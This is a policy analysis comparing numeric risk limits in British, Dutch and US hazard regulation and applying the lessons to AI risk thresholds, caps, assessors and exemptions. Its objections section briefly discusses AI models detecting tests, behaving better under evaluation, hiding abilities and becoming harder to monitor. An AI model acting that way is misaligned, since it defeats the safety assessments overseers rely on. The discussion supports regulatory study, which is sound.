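Ale (2005), in *Tolerable or Acceptable*, compared British and Dutch regulation of major industrial accidents. He warned that even numerically identical criteria may not mean the same thing in both countries, because their legal and political histories differ so much. He found it surprising that land use and levels of risk had nevertheless turned out very similar.

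Ale's finding is weak evidence that making a number legally binding matters less than it seems. The Dutch limit became law only in October 2004, so most of the land use that existed when his article appeared had developed while both countries' numbers were still policy.

Older planning decisions could also explain part of the similarity. Rimington and colleagues note that after decades of strict control, many dangerous British plants stood fairly far from homes. In most British risk analyses, the risk fell sharply near the edge of the site, and workers faced much more danger than neighbours. A country with such sites can keep public risk low without a binding limit.

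Later research on workplace safety is consistent with Ale's study. *Varieties of risk regulation in Europe* (Rothstein, Demeritt and colleagues, 2017) compared Germany, France, Britain and the Netherlands. British law openly allows regulators to weigh risk against cost, while other European countries set more ambitious goals. The study found no systematic difference in how strict the protections were, because all four countries compromised on safety. They differed in how openly they compromised and how they justified it.

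For hazardous sites, Britain considers cost when it applies the ALARP duty, whereas the Dutch government considered it when it set deadlines, exceptions and the list of protected buildings.

But similar rules do not guarantee similar results. Rimington and colleagues report that British workers died in accidents at less than half the rate of workers in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, while the Dutch rate was much closer to Britain's. They credit the British system, but differences in industry mix and accident reporting could also affect such figures.

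### Legal systems and the form of a criterion

In *Legal framework considerations in the development of risk acceptance criteria*, Hartford (2009) argues that risk criteria are primarily political constructs, which engineering and science inform but whose form is determined by a country's legal and political framework. In their later article, Ale and colleagues connect this to the difference between Roman and common law. In the Roman tradition, whatever the law does not forbid is allowed, so companies and residents need to know exactly where the limit is. In the common-law tradition, judges settle the meaning of a general duty case by case.

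This explains the contrast between the Dutch limit and the British duty well, but not the rest of the table. The United States has a common-law system but imposes binding numeric limits on rocket launches and radiation doses. The Netherlands has a single legal system, yet it made its individual-risk number binding, left its societal-risk number as guidance and announced the Groningen norm by letter.

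Germany has a civil-law system like the Netherlands, but according to the Danish Environmental Protection Agency, it does not estimate the frequency of accidents at all. German authorities choose reference accidents and set fixed distances, excluding larger accidents such as a tank collapse. CARR, a research centre at the London School of Economics, links German difficulties with the concept of risk to a legalistic policy culture. Nineteenth-century liberals regarded protection from danger as one of the state's few legitimate tasks, which makes it awkward for officials to say how much danger they will allow.

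A preference for fixed rules can lead to either a required distance or a probability limit. Hartford's point about politics is more useful than dividing the regimes by legal tradition. For example, American law allowed the NRC to put its safety goals into a regulation, but the commissioners chose not to.

### The proposed risk criteria for Dutch workers

The Dutch Ministry of Social Affairs and Employment commissioned the 2003 report by Rimington and colleagues to study British experience while it was considering numerical risk criteria for workers. One idea was a "risk dose". Analysts would assign a number to each hazard in a job, add the numbers, and compare the total with a limit. If a worker reached the limit, the employer could make the job safer or rotate staff to spread the risk.

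Suppose a worker faces a yearly risk of death of 5 in 100,000 from a machine, 2 in 100,000 from a possible explosion at the plant and 1 in 100,000 from vehicles in the yard. The total is 8 in 100,000, just below a hypothetical limit of 1 in 10,000. But Rimington and colleagues say that even risk analyses of major hazards are rarely accurate to much better than a factor of ten in either direction. With that uncertainty, the worker's true risk could be anywhere from 8 in a million to 8 in 10,000, so the estimate would be little evidence that the risk is below the limit.

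The idea came from radiation protection, and the report calls the analogy "very misleading". Instruments can measure what a radioactive source emits, and the dose accumulates in the body. But the danger from a machine depends on its guard and on the worker's training and actions. National accident statistics combine well-run and badly run workplaces, so they cannot be used to work out the risk in a particular one. The risks are also hard to add up because some hazards kill immediately and others cause disease many years later.

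Rimington and colleagues supported numerical risk analysis for simple, well-defined hazards, and suggested using the good Dutch accident records to set targets for each industry. They thought the Dutch tended to treat a calculated level of risk as a fact, while the British regarded it as the product of a particular model and its assumptions. They wrote that Britain therefore did not use its tolerability levels for precise control.

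The report reflects the views of people closely involved in the British system, including Rimington, who had run HSE and led the development of its tolerability approach. Ale and colleagues, who took Rimington's advice on parts of their article, are more critical. They argue that when a number's status is vague, neither the public nor industry can predict the outcome, and the parties can reopen any decision. They also warn that a duty to keep risk as low as reasonably practicable may become permission to make it as large as the regulator allows.

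Later events in the nuclear industry did not fully support either side. Companies treated some British levels as precise targets, contrary to the approach Rimington and colleagues described. But many of them complied without much argument instead of negotiating endlessly, as Ale and colleagues had feared they would. The objections to a risk dose have held up better because they concern the difficulty of measuring ordinary workplace risks, not how British regulators behave.

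### Limits of the comparison

Ten criteria from three countries are too few to support a general conclusion, and some are not independent. HSE's levels and ONR's objectives share an origin, and several regimes borrowed the figure of one in a million. A single new case could change the pattern. The criteria have also been tested over different periods, since the Groningen norm has existed for eleven years and the Delaney clause for nearly seventy.

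The courts decided different questions, so a regulator's success in one kind of case does not show how its numeric criterion would fare in another. American appeals courts mostly reviewed whether an agency had followed its statute and explained its decision. The Dutch court conducted a similar review for Groningen, while many of the British cases concerned an employer's liability to an injured worker. Where companies settle disputes privately with the regulator, there may be no judgment to compare.

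A more serious problem is that governments do not choose at random which limits to make binding. They may do so only where the risk is easy to calculate or measure. A worker can wear a device that records radiation dose, and officials can draw an individual-risk contour on a map. But the Dutch government refused to make societal risk binding partly because it was hard to calculate for a zoning plan. The dose limits and the Dutch individual-risk limit may have lasted because they were practical to use, regardless of their legal force.

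Cost could have a similar effect. According to Ale and colleagues, one argument for the original Dutch limits was that meeting them would not be too expensive. If governments tend to make a limit binding when most sites can already meet it, few companies will have a strong reason to challenge it. The launch limit, a rare binding limit on a risk that is hard to calculate and sometimes expensive to reduce, is also the one the regulator raised.

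## What the record suggests for AI risk thresholds

No major government has set a maximum acceptable probability for an AI disaster. The numeric thresholds in AI law are for computing power or the size of a harm, and the leading companies mostly describe dangerous capabilities in words. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal for certifying AI systems, contrasts this with aviation, where experts agreed on a failure rate of one in a billion. The older regimes are therefore most useful for judging limits that governments might still set.

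### AI thresholds in late 2026

The European Union's AI Act uses computing power to decide which general-purpose models need the closest supervision. Article 51 presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic). The developer must then assess and reduce "systemic risks" and report serious incidents. It may argue that its model is an exception, so the figure is a presumptive value. Developers may lawfully cross the threshold, but since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine those that neglect the resulting duties up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

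The EU's code of practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply, deals with risk more directly. Each signatory defines its own risk tiers, mainly by capability, and may add probability estimates. It promises to go ahead with a model only if it judges the risk acceptable. A template framework based on the code, written by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR (2025), has a separate step for this judgement. The code sets no common figure for acceptable risk, so companies choose their own criteria, much as reactor developers do under the NRC's Part 53.

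California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, but it gives no probability. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework containing their own thresholds, and follow it. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) points out that the state can penalise these developers for breaking their own framework but not for missing a common standard.

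The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. After negotiations with the governor, the state dropped this prohibition, the bill's strictest provision. The final law, which takes effect in January 2027, relies on published frameworks and incident reports, as California's does. The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

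| Instrument | What the threshold measures | Who can change it | What a breach triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Computing power | European Commission | Fines for neglecting the duties above the threshold |
| EU code of practice | Mainly capability | Each signatory, for its own tiers | Possible action under the AI Act |
| SB 53 | Computing power and size of harm | California legislature | Up to $1 million per violation |
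| RAISE Act | Computing power and size of harm | New York legislature | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks | Capability | The company | Internal action; state penalties if the law covers the commitment |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Capability and expected harm, without a number | The company | Internal action; state penalties if the law covers the commitment |

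The companies define their thresholds differently even for the same danger. OpenAI's "High" threshold for cyberattacks covers a model that can automate whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets". Google DeepMind's applies when a model gives attackers enough help for "additional expected harm at severe scale". Anterola and colleagues note that a model could meet OpenAI's test, which concerns capability, without meeting Google DeepMind's, which concerns the resulting harm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave a framework with Google DeepMind's wording a score of 4% for setting a risk tolerance. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) criticises similar wording in biological thresholds, such as "meaningful uplift", as too imprecise to enforce consistently.

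Anthropic is one of two companies that have loosened their frameworks. Version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy listed the ability to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks" as a possible reason for stronger safeguards, but left the exact threshold open. Version 3.0, of February 2026, dropped the category, though Anthropic still tests for the ability. Version 3.0 also abandoned the company's earlier commitment to slow down or stop, whatever its competitors did, rather than train or deploy a dangerous model without adequate safeguards.

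OpenAI's first framework, published in December 2023, listed persuasion as one of four tracked risks. The second, published in April 2025, removed persuasion from the list and allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urged Anthropic to reverse its "walk-back on pause commitments" and adopt quantitative thresholds. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the changes as necessary for flexibility. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) records that by August the company had also updated its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons.

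A company may also be able to choose which of its promises the law covers. Mowshowitz quotes a critic's complaint that Anthropic wrote a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework" with no binding provisions on models it uses internally. Amodei defended this on the same ground. A law that enforces a company's own framework gives the company a reason to promise as little as possible in it.

### Proposals for limits on probability

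*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) made an early case for stating directly how much risk is too much. For example, a threshold might be that a system must not raise the chance of a given amount of criminal damage by more than a given number of percentage points. A company would choose a threshold, use a risk model to find the capability at which its system would exceed it, and base its decisions mainly on tests for that capability.

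They wanted the risk threshold to inform decisions without settling them, because risk estimates were still unreliable. It would serve as a guidance value that could gain force as estimates improved. They expected a threshold to discourage companies from deciding after the fact that a risk was acceptable, but warned that it would also give companies an incentive to produce low estimates. They considered regulators the most legitimate body to set the level. Government agencies commonly set such levels in the nuclear, food, pharmaceutical and aviation industries, according to CFG, a European think tank.

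Later work has mostly tried to make the estimates usable. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out six steps for turning an attack scenario into a figure that a regulator could compare with a limit. Anterola and colleagues apply this approach to cybercrime. They multiply the number of attacks by the chance of success and the damage per success, with and without AI, and take the difference. For example, if criminals launch 10,000 attacks a year without AI, 2% succeed and each success causes $1 million in damage, the total is $200 million. If AI raises the number of attacks to 12,000 and the success rate to 3%, the total rises to $360 million, so AI adds $160 million in damage a year.

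The researchers' own calculation is for a model as capable as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. To keep the added harm below $1 billion a year, the developer would have to cut effective access to about 1.5% of what an open public service provides. This implies that public access would add roughly $67 billion of harm a year. That figure depends on the researchers' assumptions and on an estimate of global cybercrime damage that could plausibly be from $100 billion to $1 trillion. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to propose any number.

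Other proposals focus on who should decide. OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* would leave the main choices about governing advanced AI to "democratic processes". The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) replied that the blueprint gives far more detail on overriding state laws than on threshold definitions, measurement methods and the institutions that would assess companies. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed that outside assessors estimate each company's risk and that the government cap it.

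In the group's worked example, which *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) uses as an illustration, the cap reduces the probability of catastrophe during a period of very rapid AI progress from 75% to about 40%. Both figures are judgements, but they show that some advocates of a cap are working with risks far higher than older regimes accept. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a panel of 272 experts also put 18 of 24 AI risks above a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, between 2025 and 2030. A 10% chance over five years is about 2% a year, or 200 times a cap of 1 in 10,000.

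### How far outsiders can check an estimate

METR's reviews of Anthropic in 2026 are the best available test of whether anyone could enforce such a cap. In May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that there was very little risk of catastrophe from models automating research, but found that the company's report did not establish this. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a no. METR based its conclusion on other evidence, including its own tests.

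The October paper *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the claim that misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developers did not intend, posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was true as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

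The reviewers had seen only Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to redact their review or veto its publication, but did neither. Because of examples missing from the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Outsiders could therefore find weaknesses in the argument, but confirming a probability is much harder. "Low" has no fixed numeric meaning, so a reviewer can agree that a risk is low without knowing whether it is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000.

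METR had much more access for its next assessment, in November, but the public saw less of the evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

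The public version of Anthropic's report said that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version called a factor above 2 plausible, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. The evidence was open to several interpretations and could not distinguish 1.97 from 2, so the public wording made the result look clearer than it was.

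Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of verification is premature because companies' safety claims are too imprecise to prove or disprove. Cotra says outside investigators should first gather and publish much more evidence about the risk.

### One cap and two assessors

Suppose a law caps the yearly chance that a company's AI causes a disaster at 1 in 10,000. Two competent assessors examine the same company, and each multiplies three probabilities.

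| | Assessor A | Assessor B |
|---|---|---|
| A model tries to do something very dangerous during the year | 1% | 5% |
| The company's safeguards fail to stop it | 5% | 20% |
| The result is a disaster | 2% | 10% |
| Yearly chance of a disaster | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

The assessors differ by a factor of only four or five at each step, but by a factor of 100 overall. Teams assessing chemical plants can differ by as much, and AI experts differ by far more. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) cites estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe ranging from effectively zero to 99%.

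Averaging the two results does not resolve the dispute. The ordinary average is about 1 in 2,000, five times the cap. The geometric mean, a common choice for figures that differ by orders of magnitude, is exactly 1 in 10,000, so the company would comply with no margin.

If the cap is a legal limit, the company may operate under A's figure but must stop under B's. The company would cite A in court and its opponents would cite B. The judges would probably defer to the regulator's choice, as the D.C. Circuit did over the potency of ethylene oxide. If the regulator chose B's method, the company would have to reduce its risk tenfold, for example by cutting its safeguards' failure rate from 20% to 2%. This gives the company a strong reason to improve its safeguards, and an equally strong reason to persuade the regulator that the rate is already 2%.

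If the cap is a presumptive value, B's figure alone doesn't stop the company. But the regulator must explain why it prefers A's estimate, or why it would allow the risk even if B is right. A court could annul a decision that ignored B. The regulator could then approve the same model with better reasons, and the model might stay in use in the meantime, as gas production in Groningen continued after the 2017 ruling. This matters most if the company has published the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, because nobody can recall every copy.

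If the cap were guidance, the regulator could treat B's figure as a reason to examine the company more closely, but it would have to rely on some other legal duty to force a change. Under a duty like the British one, it could ask whether the company had left out a reasonably practicable safeguard. SB 53 has no such duty, so the cap would matter only if the company put it in its own framework.

How strict the cap is also depends on how a disaster is defined. For an accident with 50 deaths, 1 in 10,000 a year is twice as strict as HSE's figure but 250 times looser than the old Dutch orientation value. The Dutch formula, if extended to a million deaths, would give a limit of one in a million billion a year, and no risk analysis could demonstrate a probability that low.

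Whoever sets a threshold also has to decide whether to measure risk per interaction or per year, and whether to measure it for each company or across all of them. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) shows that a system that looks safe per interaction can look dangerous per year. If one conversation in 10 billion caused a serious injury, a trillion conversations a year would cause about a hundred. Ten companies that each just met the cap of 1 in 10,000 per year would together create a yearly risk of about 1 in 1,000.

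### What to make binding

The older regimes suggest making a rule binding where an inspector can check compliance, as with safety distances and radiation doses. The chance of an AI disaster, like the risk of a rocket launch, is much harder to check.

For AI, the binding rules could require companies to test models before using them internally, protect the weights from theft, give outside assessors access and apply stronger safeguards after specified test results. Anterola and colleagues propose requiring stronger safeguards if a model completes even one full run of a 32-step simulated cyberattack on a company's network. No model had done this before 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then succeeded in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in six.

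The rule would have to specify how much computing power a model can use on each attempt, because models do better with more. Otherwise, a regulator could weaken the rule by changing that amount, without changing the rule's wording. The number of attempts also matters, since two successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 3% to 56%.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes a similar combination in the nuclear industry. Reactor designers must show that a plant withstands specified accidents, whatever their probability, and also calculate how often thousands of possible accidents would occur. The fixed requirements provide protection when the probabilities are wrong.

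The probability cap would work better as a presumptive value than as a legal limit, at least while assessors' estimates differ this much. Given the expert panel's figures, a strict limit could stop most advanced AI development. A legislature that wants that result should ban the activity openly instead of relying on a disputed calculation. Without an open ban, the government would face strong pressure to accept low estimates or suspend the limit, as Congress suspended the saccharin ban.

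Non-binding guidance would leave the public with little recourse if the regulator ignored it, unless the regulator had adopted it as policy, as the minister had in Groningen.

A presumptive cap would also need a duty to reduce risks below the cap where the cost is reasonable, and that duty needs a stopping point. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, criticised a draft that required companies to reduce the risks of certain AI systems "as far as possible". European rules for medical devices had used the same phrase, which the Commission had interpreted as leaving no room for cost. The bodies that certified devices no longer knew when a company had done enough, and some consultants told clients to keep their cost analysis in a separate document. A published cost test would make this analysis visible.

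### Who should control the calculation

If companies choose the method, they will tend to choose one like A's. A single official method prevents this, but a mistake in it can affect a whole industry, and no method for AI is mature enough for that much trust. As a compromise, the regulator could appoint at least two assessors, publish all their results and decide in advance how to combine them. For example, the regulator could use the highest estimate unless it gives reasons for preferring a lower one.

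The proposal by ARI (2026), a US advocacy group, goes partly in this direction. Under it, the government would accredit the assessors and, in the final phase, assign one for each type of risk. That would make it harder for a company to choose an assessor likely to give a favourable result. But with only one assessor for each risk, the public would not see how much competent assessors disagree.

The method should also specify what the risk is compared with. Many developers use "marginal risk", the risk their model adds to a baseline, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that they choose different baselines. If five companies have equally dangerous models, each can say its own adds no risk because criminals could use one of the other four, and all five would meet the cap.

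Methods for estimating risk will have to change as knowledge improves. The regulator could keep a set of past cases and recalculate them whenever it revises the method, to show whether revisions were weakening the limit. If the estimated risk of every old model fell tenfold, the regulator would have to cite the evidence for the change.

### Exemptions and lawsuits

Some exemptions will be necessary, such as for a model that researchers need to study in isolation. The FAA's 2013 waiver for the Falcon 9 is a reasonable pattern to follow because it still capped the total risk. The presidential exemptions from air-pollution rules are a pattern to avoid because they require no estimate of anyone's risk.

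An AI exemption should therefore state the estimated risk, set a temporary limit on that risk and expire on a fixed date. The regulator should publish each exemption and report how many are in force. Because companies will object that publication reveals trade secrets, the regulator can keep technical details confidential and still publish the estimate, the reasons and the expiry date. Internal use is particularly important because a company can run a dangerous model for months before releasing it. If the law doesn't cover internal use, companies won't need exemptions for it, and the public record won't show any.

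Under SB 53, only California's attorney general can seek civil penalties. Letting everyone sue companies over the cap would be hard to manage, since almost anyone could be a victim of a global disaster, and judges would have to choose between A and B. A narrower right would let residents and public-interest groups sue the regulator if it failed to apply the cap, explain a departure from it or publish an exemption. Courts in several of the older regimes already review regulators in this way. Companies should be able to challenge the regulator on the same grounds.

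Litigation would often be too slow for AI. In the Dutch gas case, the court gave the minister a year to make a new decision. ARI would let the government issue emergency orders to stop a dangerous activity first, and the company could then contest the order in a prompt court review.

### Objections

Critics of a numeric cap can point out that there are no statistics on AI disasters. Ten years without a disaster would not show whether A or B was right, because the probability of such a record is 99.99% on A's estimate and 99% on B's. Regulators have had the same problem with nuclear reactors, and they estimate the risk of rare accidents from the rates of pump failure, valve failure and human error. For AI, there is some comparable data on cyberattacks but almost none on models that escape control. The lack of data is therefore a strong objection to a binding probability limit, but a weaker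 one to a presumptive limit that forces a company and its regulator to state their assumptions.

The speed of AI development is another difficulty. The Dutch took eleven years to turn their promised risk limit into a decree, and several generations of AI models could appear in that time. Even METR's October review came out more than three months after the date the risk estimate applied to. A statute could set the duties and procedures and leave the numbers to a regulator that reviews them on a fixed schedule, as ARI proposes. Each review would also be an opportunity to weaken the numbers, which is another reason to publish the old and new results together.

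The most serious objection is that an AI model, unlike a gas tank, may detect that it is being tested and behave better than it would in normal use. Anthropic's risk report lists as a limitation that this awareness may be more common than the company believes. The British government's AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening.

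One reply is to assume that the model will misbehave and test whether it could do serious damage despite the safeguards. In the table, this means setting the first probability to 100% and concentrating on the other two. Assessor A's total would rise from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, ten times the cap. The assumption removes one disputed number but gives a much stricter result. The approach also works only if the model cannot hide its abilities, so it only partly answers the objection. The October review relied mainly on limited capabilities, which will stop being reassuring as models improve.

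### Where the comparison fails

The older regimes mostly protect people near a hazard, and distance is one of their main tools. A town can keep homes away from a chemical plant, but distance would not protect anyone from a global AI disaster. A national cap on AI risk also wouldn't restrict companies abroad, whereas the Dutch limit protects a house in the Netherlands even if Belgium has no limit.

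Attackers also adapt, so estimates of misuse can go out of date even if the model stays the same. A criminal may look for the weakest safeguard that an assessment reveals, whereas publishing a pump's failure rate does not change how often the pump fails.

Regulators of older industries have learned from accidents that were serious but limited, such as Three Mile Island and the Enschede explosion. AI regulators may learn similar lessons from smaller incidents, but those incidents might not resemble the catastrophe that matters most, which could be so large that no one could revise the limit afterward.
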